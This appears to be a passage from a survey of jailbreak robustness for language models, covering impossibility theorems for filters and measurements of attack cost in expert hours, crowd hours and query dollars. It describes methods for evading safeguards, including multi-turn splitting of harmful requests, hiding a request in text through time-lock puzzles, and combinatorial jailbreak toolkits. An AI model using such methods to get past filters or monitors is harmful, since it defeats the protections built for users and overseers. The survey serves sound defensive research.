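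Pratap and colleagues also spread harmful requests over four turns of a conversation. A monitor checked the conversation after each turn. 42% of these attacks succeeded, and the monitor raised an alarm in only about 12% of the successful ones. They don't report the success rate without the monitor, so it's unclear whether the monitor helped.

The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it can't make a model comply, yet DeepSeek's rate went from 0% to 11%. Randomness in the models' answers may explain this. The audit may also have run the defence differently from the way its designers did. It counts 91 jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version was judged unsafe, whereas the original procedure blocks a prompt if even one shortened version is judged unsafe.

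This is consistent with the certificates, because semantic jailbreaks lie outside their perturbation sets, but it shows how little those sets cover. The prompts came mostly from public collections, and nobody had adapted them to the defences.

### Vassilev's theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove that no filter can stop every jailbreak. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The argument uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

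1. A policy blocks certain prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy also blocks.
2. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof.
3. Choose a number n and consider, for each blocked prompt x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many x.
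4. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
5. This program is short, because n appears in it only once. If n is a million, writing it takes 20 bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the program has 10,020 bits, far fewer than n.
6. If the program ever stopped, it would be a short program that outputs x, although the checker had just accepted a proof that no short program does. So it never stops, and the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any x.

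The argument does show that some true statements about blocked prompts have no proof the checker would accept. Vassilev concludes from this that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". NIST likewise said in its June 2026 announcement that the proof implies there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

That conclusion does not follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output x, not about whether x is harmful or whether a filter catches it. Every x in the proof is, by definition, a prompt that the policy blocks. A filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that outputs it.

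A filter that blocks every prompt shows the gap in the proof. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so every step of the proof applies to it, yet no prompt evades it. Such a filter is useless, as Robey and colleagues point out about a model that never answers. But the theorem doesn't require a filter to let any prompt through, so it can't explain why useful filters fail.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. The checker then accepts no proof of it, but only because it is false, so this case doesn't produce an unprovable truth.

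NIST advises developers to keep searching for new jailbreaks, keep updating their safeguards against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds, so that new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. This is good advice because of the long record of broken defences, rather than the theorem. Even a valid proof that some jailbreak exists wouldn't show how long it takes to find, and Vassilev notes that the theorem gives attackers no method for finding one.

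### Rules for programs

AI agents also write programs and ask to run them. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) proves a limit on judging such programs from their code. In the paper's example, a gatekeeper must never let a program open a safe, and it approves a program only on evidence a machine can check. No finite rulebook can approve every program that never opens the safe and none that do.

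The proof rests on the halting problem, Turing's result that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Consider a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true, and the conjecture was still unproved when the paper appeared. Even if the safe stays shut for a million steps, the next step might open it. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program long enough, but it can't recognise every harmless program. For the rules "always answer eventually" and "never let the output depend on a secret", it can't reliably confirm either violations or compliance.

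Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because any rulebook that never approves a harmful program also leaves out a harmless one. For any such rulebook, one can write a program that searches the rulebook for approval of itself and opens the safe if it finds any. The rulebook can't approve this program, because approval would make it harmful. The program therefore never opens the safe, so it is harmless but unapproved. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook, since it needs little more than a copy of it.

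In the terms used for verifiers, a gatekeeper for arbitrary programs can't be both sound and complete. It can still be sound if it rejects some harmless programs, for example by approving only programs that contain no command for opening the safe and can't create one. Pérez-Acle suggests that a gatekeeper should look for a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program.

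A time limit also makes every case decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. However, a gatekeeper that is always right needs nearly the whole time limit to check some programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, this difficulty was not typical and came from programs designed to cause it. The theorem also doesn't show that prompt filters must fail, because a chatbot with a limit on reply length can't run forever.

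### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot both stop harmful prompts and pass nearly all prompts from an innocent source. The second requirement rules out a filter that blocks everything. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

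The standard puzzle asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to start with r and square t times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver needs ten squarings. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and computes the answer, 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger t.

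An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the request with the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker generates an innocent text with a language model, using these bits for the model's random choices. If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely as the next word, a 0 selects "cat" and a 1 selects "dog".
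3. The target model works out the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this text from innocent text, so it has to either let the attack through or block innocent prompts as well.

Unlike Vassilev's argument, this one proves that harmful prompts evade the filter. But it needs a target model built to decode the hidden message. An ordinary chatbot would just respond to the innocent text. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a flaw that had seemed like a theoretical edge case. The result matters most to anyone guarding a model they don't trust, such as one with a hidden backdoor.

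Checking the model's answers as well as its prompts might help, since a plainly written bomb recipe is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can also fail, even if they run for longer than the model. Their proof covers only harm that a puzzle hides in the answer so that no efficient program can recognise it.

They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This goes further than their theorems, which show that some models can't be guarded this way but don't show this for the models now in use. The result for prompts also doesn't rule out a filter that uses as much computing time as the model, or one that can inspect the model's internal workings. But a filter as capable as the model would be expensive, and the developer would have to make sure it could be trusted.

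## Whether theory can set a minimum cost for an attacker

Setting a minimum on an attacker's effort would require a proof that finding a break takes at least a certain amount of work, even if one exists. Certificates don't provide this for breaks outside their radius. Cryptographers have long made guarantees of roughly this kind, and some researchers have tried to prove similar ones for classifiers and language models.

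### A guarantee measured in work

AES-128, a version of the most widely used cipher, encrypts data with a 128-bit secret key. An attacker who tries the 2^128 possible keys one by one has to try half of them on average. At a trillion keys a second, this takes about 5 × 10^18 years, roughly 400 million times the age of the universe. The attack is certain to succeed eventually, so the protection comes entirely from the amount of computation it requires. Each extra bit in the key doubles that amount and adds very little to the computation needed for encryption.

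The calculation assumes that there is no shortcut, which no one has proved. Anyone can check a guessed key quickly by decrypting a message with it, so a proof that some family of ciphers stays hard to break as its keys grow would show that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be solved quickly. That would settle the P versus NP question, which is still open. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, compare the claimed strength of schemes with the best proven lower bound. For essentially every scheme in use, including AES, the gap is nearly as large as the claimed strength.

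Cryptographers can prove reductions, which turn any attack on a scheme into a method of solving a problem they believe to be hard. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the attacker's chance of success is limited by the chance of solving the problem. The reduction is tight if the two chances are about equal. If it allows the attacker's chance to be a million times higher, and the best solver with given resources succeeds once in a trillion attempts, the proof only limits the attacker to one success in a million attempts.

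The evidence for the hard problem itself is that many capable people have attacked it for decades and failed.

### How long these guarantees last

Some failures are predictable. DES, an older cipher, had a 56-bit key, so an average search takes ten hours at a trillion keys a second. Gupta and Rana's list of attack costs gives $250,000 for a brute-force search in 1998. SIKE, a much newer scheme, instead failed without warning when researchers found a shortcut that breaks it in about an hour on a laptop.

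Gupta and Rana collected 22 cryptographic schemes and assumptions, of which 10 had been broken, at ages from 6 to 22 years. They estimated a survival curve that also counts the 12 unbroken ones up to their present age. The estimated share still unbroken falls below half at 22 years, when it is 45% (95% interval 26% to 77%).

The median depends on a single case, the break of SHA-1, a function for computing short fingerprints of files. Just before 22 years the curve stands at 52%, and that break takes it below half. Gupta and Rana date the break to 2017, when researchers produced two files with the same fingerprint. But others had published a theoretical attack in 2005, and using that date would lower the median to 17 years. Types of scheme also differ widely. Factoring and discrete logarithms, the problems behind most of today's public-key encryption, have each survived for 40 years or more,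 while all four of the multivariate and knapsack schemes on the list were broken within 17 years.

Schemes can also weaken gradually. ML-KEM-768, a standard for exchanging keys, relies on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Between 2008 and 2016, better methods reduced the estimated work of solving a problem of that size from 2^264 steps to 2^186, with no further improvement in the next nine years. The unit of work is also open to dispute. Multiplying the steps by the memory they need raises the estimate to 2^318, which changes ML-KEM-768 from slightly weaker than AES-192 to far stronger.

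AI systems are now also used to search for shortcuts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST is considering as a standard. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small test version, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on one server. The larger HAWK-512 was designed to have 128 bits of security, meaning that breaking it would take about 2^128 steps. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) puts its security after the attack at 108 bits or less, which means at least a million times less work to break it. The same AI model also sped up an attack on a shortened AES with 7 of its 10 rounds but found nothing against the full cipher, which Aumasson considers perhaps the more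 significant result.

A cryptographic scheme can be broken even if the problem it relies on remains hard. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find flaws in eight published constructions. In each case the flaw was in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem. One of the constructions was a commitment scheme, which is supposed to lock its user into one message but could be opened to show any message.

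So cryptographic guarantees are conditional and can expire, but they do give an attacker's cost in definite units.

### Counting the questions an attacker must ask

One way to avoid unproven assumptions is to limit the attacker's information instead of their computing power. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the data, the correct answers and the training method. The attacker doesn't know which examples the classifier was trained on, and can learn about the classifier only by sending it inputs and seeing which of two classes it assigns them. After these queries, the attacker must commit to a plan that changes every input by at most ε. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could.

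Their general bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can arrive at no more than 2^q different plans. Suppose any one plan succeeds against at most a share p of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then 2^q plans cover at most a share 2^q · p. To fail with probability at most κ, the attacker therefore needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/p).

The logarithm makes large bounds hard to obtain. If p is one in a million and κ is 1%, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Proving that an attack takes at least a million queries would require p to be about 2^(−1,000,000).

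Głuch and Urbanke get their strongest result for nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their task, the two classes lie on parallel lines in a plane. For this theorem, the attacker must cause nearly as many errors as one with full knowledge. The number of queries the attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because what the attacker learns about one stretch of the lines doesn't help on distant stretches. If the classifier instead separates the classes with a straight line, the attacker can find two points on that line by repeated halving, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of training examples.

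They also study a simple network that separates two spheres, one inside the other, in d dimensions. They prove that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to d, but only for a simplified model of the network's errors. Extending the result to the network itself relies on a conjecture. They expect an attack with about d² queries to succeed, since about that many numbers describe the network's boundary.

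A further theorem covers any training method for which no input within the attacker's reach is much more likely than average to be misclassified. The bound is

log₂(η/(3Cδ)),

where δ is the error rate without an attack, η is the share of inputs that an attacker with full knowledge could make the classifier get wrong, and C is how many times likelier than δ an error can be at the worst input. In an earlier experiment with the spheres, a network had an estimated error rate of 10^−20, yet small changes could fool it on half of all inputs. With C = 1, the formula guarantees only 64 queries for this extraordinarily accurate network. For an error rate of one in a million, it guarantees 18.

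None of these bounds applies to a deployed image classifier or chatbot. An attacker who has the weights needs no queries. The definition also concerns attacks across the whole range of inputs, while a real attacker may need to succeed only once. Against the nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, that attacker could query only the part of the line around a single input.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a minimum number of queries for an attack on a language model. They treat the attack as an attempt to infer a hidden fact T, such as whether the model will comply or refuse. If each reply reveals at most I bits about T, they argue that an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries.

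The published formula cannot be right for a yes-or-no fact. If every reply reveals T completely, I is 1 bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for an error rate of 1%. The proof mistakenly uses an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty as a lower limit on the information needed. For two equally likely answers, the correct bound at this error rate is about 0.92/I, roughly a seventh of the published value. The published formula does hold when T has many possible values, as when an attacker tries to reconstruct a hidden system prompt.

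Applying the theorem to jailbreaks is also a problem. An attacker wants a prompt that works, and knowing whether the model will refuse a given prompt does not provide one. The theorem also needs the largest value of I over all possible prompts, but Kaneko and Baldwin estimate I only for the attacks they ran, using methods that tend to underestimate it. A new kind of prompt could reveal more and succeed sooner.

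The experiments are more informative than the theorem. On seven models, attacks that adapted to the model's replies took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the probabilities of its tokens, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's full reasoning. Hiding the probabilities and reasoning therefore seems to considerably increase the number of queries these attacks need, but it does not set a minimum for other attacks.

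### Making the attack a hard problem

Another approach relies on the hardness assumptions of cryptography. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start with a fragile classifier and attach a digital signature to every input. A signature is a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The new classifier gives the original classifier's answer if the signature is valid and reports tampering if it is not.

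An attacker who changes the original input has to forge a new signature, and no efficient way to do that is known. To stop the attacker from substituting their own public key instead, the key is written in an error-correcting code, which adds redundant information so that a reader can undo a limited number of changes. Suppose the code can correct 999 changed bits, the signature has 256 bits, and changing 10 bits of the input would fool the original classifier. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs at most 266 changes, 10 for the input and 256 for a forged signature. An attacker who can't forge signatures will almost never succeed, even with 999 changes, except on inputs the classifier already gets wrong.

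Some systems can't report tampering instead of giving an answer, so Garg and colleagues also construct a task where the classifier always answers. The correct label is "1" if the input carries many copies of a valid signature and "0" if it carries none. An attacker can't spoil every copy within the permitted number of changes, and can't turn a "0" into a "1" without forging a signature. Efficient attackers therefore almost always fail, while an attacker with unlimited computing power can fool the classifier on half of all inputs.

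They also prove a converse, that hard problems must exist if unlimited attackers do noticeably better than efficient ones and the training method, the data and the distance measure are all efficient to compute. A program can translate "find an adversarial example for this input" into a logical formula like those in 3-SAT. If such formulas were always easy to solve, efficient attackers would find every adversarial example that exists. A proof of this kind of robustness therefore has to rest on an unproven assumption, as in cryptography.

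The protection comes from the signatures, and the underlying network is as fragile as before. Photographs of road signs don't come with signatures, and having the camera sign its pictures would not stop anyone from putting a sticker on the sign. Because every input in the first construction carries its own key, an attacker free to rewrite the whole input can create a new key and sign anything with it. The guarantee still holds only within a radius, so it does not protect against a chatbot user who writes the entire prompt.

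Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this kind of robustness. They suggest that researchers might be able to prove better guarantees for existing defences by considering only efficient attackers. Adversarially trained networks are the obvious candidates, since known attacks fail on many images that no verifier can certify. But no one has identified a hard problem that an attacker would have to solve to fool these networks. Many defences looked strong until someone designed a better attack, so the failure of known attacks is weak evidence that such a problem exists. Garg and colleagues also cite a proof that computational hardness can't help when the parts of an input are independent and changes are measured by how many parts differ. In that case, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples that change only a small share of the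 parts.

### Defenders who must outspend attackers

Recent work looks for bounds that depend on how much computing power each side has. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, measure this power by the number of basic logic operations. They allow the attacker to submit any input, so the result doesn't depend on a radius. The defender may flag suspicious inputs, and the attack fails if the rate of flags on the attacker's inputs differs noticeably from the rate on ordinary inputs.

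They prove that every classification task that can be learned with somewhat fewer than √S operations has at least one of the following:

- a defence that uses about S operations and withstands every attacker with far fewer than √S
- an attack that uses about S operations and fools every defender with far fewer than √S

The proof treats attack and defence as a game in which each side chooses among all programs below the size limit. One side can secure a good average result by choosing at random from a fairly short list of programs, and combining those programs gives either the defence or the attack. This improves on an earlier result in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), which allowed a third possibility, a hidden watermark in the model.

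Public-key encryption can be used to build a task where the attacker wins. Each input contains a bit in plain form and an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. A classifier can learn to read the plain bit. The attacker replaces the plain bit with a random one, so the classifier is wrong half the time, and a defender can't detect the change without breaking the encryption.

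Where a defence exists, the defender needs far more computation relative to the attacker than in cryptography. Ignoring constant factors, a defender who uses 10^24 operations, about as many as it takes to train a large language model, is protected only against attackers who use fewer than 10^12. A graphics card can perform that many in less than a second. The guarantee is also weak. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker either causes errors on at most 25% of inputs or changes the rate of flags by at least 0.00005, which is one flag in 20,000 inputs. The theorem does not establish which of the two possibilities applies to a particular task.

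The proof doesn't extend to systems that generate text, because it relies on each input having only one correct answer. For such systems, Gluch and colleagues construct a task where computing after the question arrives provably helps a defender. Each correct answer must continue a long calculation. An attacker can defeat any fixed model by feeding the model's answers back to it until it fails, then encrypting the failing question so that it looks ordinary. A defender who does fresh computation on each question can continue the calculation from wherever the attacker stopped. Using about S operations in training and about √S on each question, this defender withstands attackers who use about S operations.

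This ratio is much better for the defender, but the task is artificial and the proof assumes several strong cryptographic tools. Gluch and colleagues see the result as formal support for experiments in which language models resisted more attacks when they reasoned for longer. But their defender does a separate calculation without using the trained model, and it is still not known whether any task requires a robust defender to use that model.

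## Measuring how much effort a break takes

No theorem sets a minimum effort for breaking a deployed chatbot, so testers estimate it by attacking the chatbot. They have recorded the hours worked by a few experts or by large crowds, the price of queries, and the number of strategies tried. In most of these tests, they look for universal jailbreaks.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since late 2023 and has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert searched each system for a jailbreak that worked on requests for help with biological misuse. This took 10 minutes for the older system and over 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks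 worked about equally well.

That ratio depends on what attackers already knew. The expert broke the older system by exploiting a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a jailbreak for the newer one. Had the weakness not been public, the older system would probably have taken longer to break. Anyone who obtained the new jailbreak could reuse it in minutes until the developer fixed the weakness. Each figure also comes from a single search by a specialist, and another search of the same system might have taken a very different amount of time. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

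*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives more figures from the institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, because an attacker can remove their safeguards with little effort. An attack time therefore means little without the type of request and the type of access. Davies, who leads the red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

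The institute found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks, although some researchers had expected more capable models to resist better without extra defences. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the large improvements to the money and work that some developers put into safeguards. The comparison uses the success rate of a fixed collection of attacks, so the link between capability and the hours an expert needs to break a model could be stronger or weaker.

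In 2026 the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, and probably describes the same test.

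Six hours is far more than the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology. Developers may have extended their strongest safeguards to cyberattacks, but two tests of different models are too few to establish a trend. What an hour of expert time includes may also be changing. Against another system, the red team used a program that sent thousands of prompts, so an hour can include a lot of uncounted computation.

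### The hours of a crowd

Anthropic has run two much larger tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers. The company trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

In the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded model over two months. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half the average for an unguarded model's answers. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions.

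The participants did not clock in and out, so Sharma and colleagues inferred their hours from usage logs. They divided time into equal blocks and counted a block as fully worked if the participant sent at least one query in it. For example, queries at 10:05, 10:20 and 11:40 fall in two blocks, which count as one hour of work if blocks last half an hour and two hours if they last an hour. To choose the block length, the researchers surveyed 69 participants about their hours and picked the length that best reproduced the total they reported.

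This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues obtained the interval by repeatedly resampling the survey answers. They checked the procedure by fitting it to 45 respondents and predicting the total for the other 24. The usual 90% interval was much too narrow, and had to be widened to cover 99.9% of the resampled results before it contained the right total 90% of the time. Even this wider interval does not account for participants exaggerating their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

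The total equals more than two years of full-time work for one person, but the average active participant spent only about 26 hours. One attacker who kept going for two years could build on everything learned so far, whereas people who work separately repeat one another's early mistakes. The test is therefore good evidence that most people with some experience would fail to break the system in a few dozen hours, but much weaker evidence about what a single persistent attacker could do.

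The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to sell. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a fault in the set-up had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this report because the classifier itself had worked. Excluding it is reasonable for a test of the classifier, but a real attacker would have kept the answers.

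The second test was a public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats and worked for an estimated 3,700 hours in total. All 339 got past the first question, so the count seems to leave out anyone who didn't. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and adjust the jailbreak for several questions.

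Participants spent a combined 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak, or two counting the borderline case. The winners spent far less time, since the demonstration lasted only a week. The 3,700 hours also include any work other participants did after the first success.

Anthropic says the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

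### Dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort by what an attacker pays for queries. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker already has a toolkit of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In June and July 2026, the researchers tried 1,000 randomly chosen combinations on leading models.

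They had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains, and used three stages to avoid running every combination on every request:

1. They tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 other requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the rest on all 72 requests. A combination that worked on at least 75%, or 54 requests, counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

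Researchers found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting each combination once even if it worked in several domains. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The average cost per jailbreak was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so the two searches cost roughly $3,650 and $5,000.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI overstates the result of the $58 attack by saying it obtained harmful information in every domain tested. A combination needed to pass in only one domain to count, and Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

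An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected effort of finding the first. Their attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. Otherwise, the attacker continues to 103 attempts in total, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably. The search stops at the first combination that passes. The calculation also gives less weight to near-duplicate jailbreaks. The table shows the results.

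| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

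How weak a domain appears depends heavily on the measure. For cyber requests on Grok, the average amount spent per jailbreak was $24, but the expected cost of the first jailbreak is $206. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by average spending, but the strongest of the four domains in which Grok failed by the cost of the first jailbreak. The cost also depends on the attacker's plan. Without the initial test on 8 requests, Grok's median cost across the domains rises from $164 to $925, and Gemini's from $393 to $3,300. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

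The entries "over $14,200" are censored results, meaning the test ended before any break and so gives only a lower limit. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries would be 5%. So when 1,000 tries all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of combinations work, and that an attacker would need at least 333 tries on average. The lower limit on the expected cost is therefore about a third of the cost of the failed search, though a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try.

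The figure of $14,200 seems too high for the attacker in the table. It is the same for all four models, although the method multiplies by each model's own price per attempt. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the initial test and makes all 103 attempts with every combination. Against a strong model, almost nothing passes the initial test, so the attacker in the table would make only about 8 attempts per combination. Reducing the $14,200 limit in proportion gives about $1,100.

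The Grok results suggest the same problem. The table gives a lower limit of $14,200 for biology alone, but the entire random search cost about $3,650, a third of which is about $1,200. If the limit were $1,100, the demonstrated gap between Grok's weakest domain and the two strongest models would be about elevenfold instead of more than a hundredfold. The true gap could still be far larger, because no one has found what a universal jailbreak of the stronger models costs with this toolkit.

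All these figures leave out the attacker's time, the cost of building the toolkit, and the attacker's skill, which made a large difference. Of the 500 combinations one experienced red-teamer put together by hand, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random combinations. Someone with that experience would pay much less for queries, but that price would not include the hours spent choosing the combinations.

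The grading introduces smaller errors. The automatic graders missed 24% of the attempts that human judges counted as successful, so a break may take somewhat less effort than measured. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

The toolkit's most serious omission is attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues used only attacks fixed in advance, because running adaptive ones on so many requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the lower limits are least informative for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models that did best.

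### Strategies tried

An attack's success rate within a fixed budget doesn't show how early the successes came. To measure this, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, use survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. They tested AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools, on 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. For each of the 176 versions, an automated attacker tried up to ten strategies, with up to ten turns of conversation per strategy, and stopped at the first success.

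The survival function gives the share of tasks that remain unbroken after s strategies, and the discovery function gives the share already broken. Talokar and colleagues summarise the discovery curve in one number, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10),

where Dis(s) is the share broken by strategy s. The result lies between 0 and 10, and a higher number means that the agent fails more often, sooner or both.

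Suppose two agents each carry out half of the harmful tasks within ten strategies. The first agent complies with all of those tasks on the first strategy, so its curve is at 0.5 from the start and its RMJD is 5. The second complies only on the tenth, so its RMJD is 0.5. The attack success rate is the same for both, but the second agent is much harder to break.

Agents with the same RMJD can also differ in how they fail. An agent that resists five strategies on every task and always gives in to the sixth has an RMJD of 0 + 5 × 1 = 5, the same as the agent that fails immediately on half the tasks and never on the rest. The full curves would distinguish them, because an attacker limited to five strategies would succeed on none of the first agent's tasks and half of the second's.

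In English, the open-weight model Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 out of 100 for how much of the harmful tasks it completed after a single request. It scored 67.8 with up to five strategies and 72.7 with up to ten, so most of the increase came early. X-Teaming, another automated attacker, reached only 27.0 against the same model with up to five strategies. It was designed for chatbots, which may explain its poor result with agents. Because five strategies from one attacker can achieve far more than five from another, the number of strategies is not a consistent measure of effort.

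Talokar and colleagues also compared attacks in seven languages to estimate how language affects the hazard rate, which here means the chance that the next strategy works if all earlier ones have failed. Attacks did not consistently succeed more often in languages with less training data, although many earlier studies of chatbots had found that they did.

### Why the units do not convert

GPT-5.5 is the only model here with results from two kinds of test. The Decoder reported that experts at the UK AI Security Institute broke it in six hours. Timm and colleagues, however, tried all 1,500 of their combinations and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, so it looks as strong as the best models when effort is measured in dollars. The tests were some weeks apart and OpenAI had updated its safeguards in between, so FAR.AI may have attacked a stronger version. But the experts could also learn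 from each failure, which the toolkit could not do.

The exchange rate between hours and dollars therefore depends on the model. If an expert costs an assumed $100 an hour, the queries for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost as much as 35 minutes of the expert's time. Against GPT-5.5, six hours of the expert's time would cost $600, while the toolkit found nothing. Fixed attacks are cheap while a model has well-known weaknesses, but once those run out, spending more on the same attacks may achieve little.

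Computing time is no easier to convert into an attacker's effort. OpenAI reports spending the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of its GPT-5.6 models. At an assumed $1 an hour, that search would cost about $700,000, roughly 50 times FAR.AI's published lower limit for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker may need less computing time, because they can stop at the first weakness that works, while a developer looks for many to repair.

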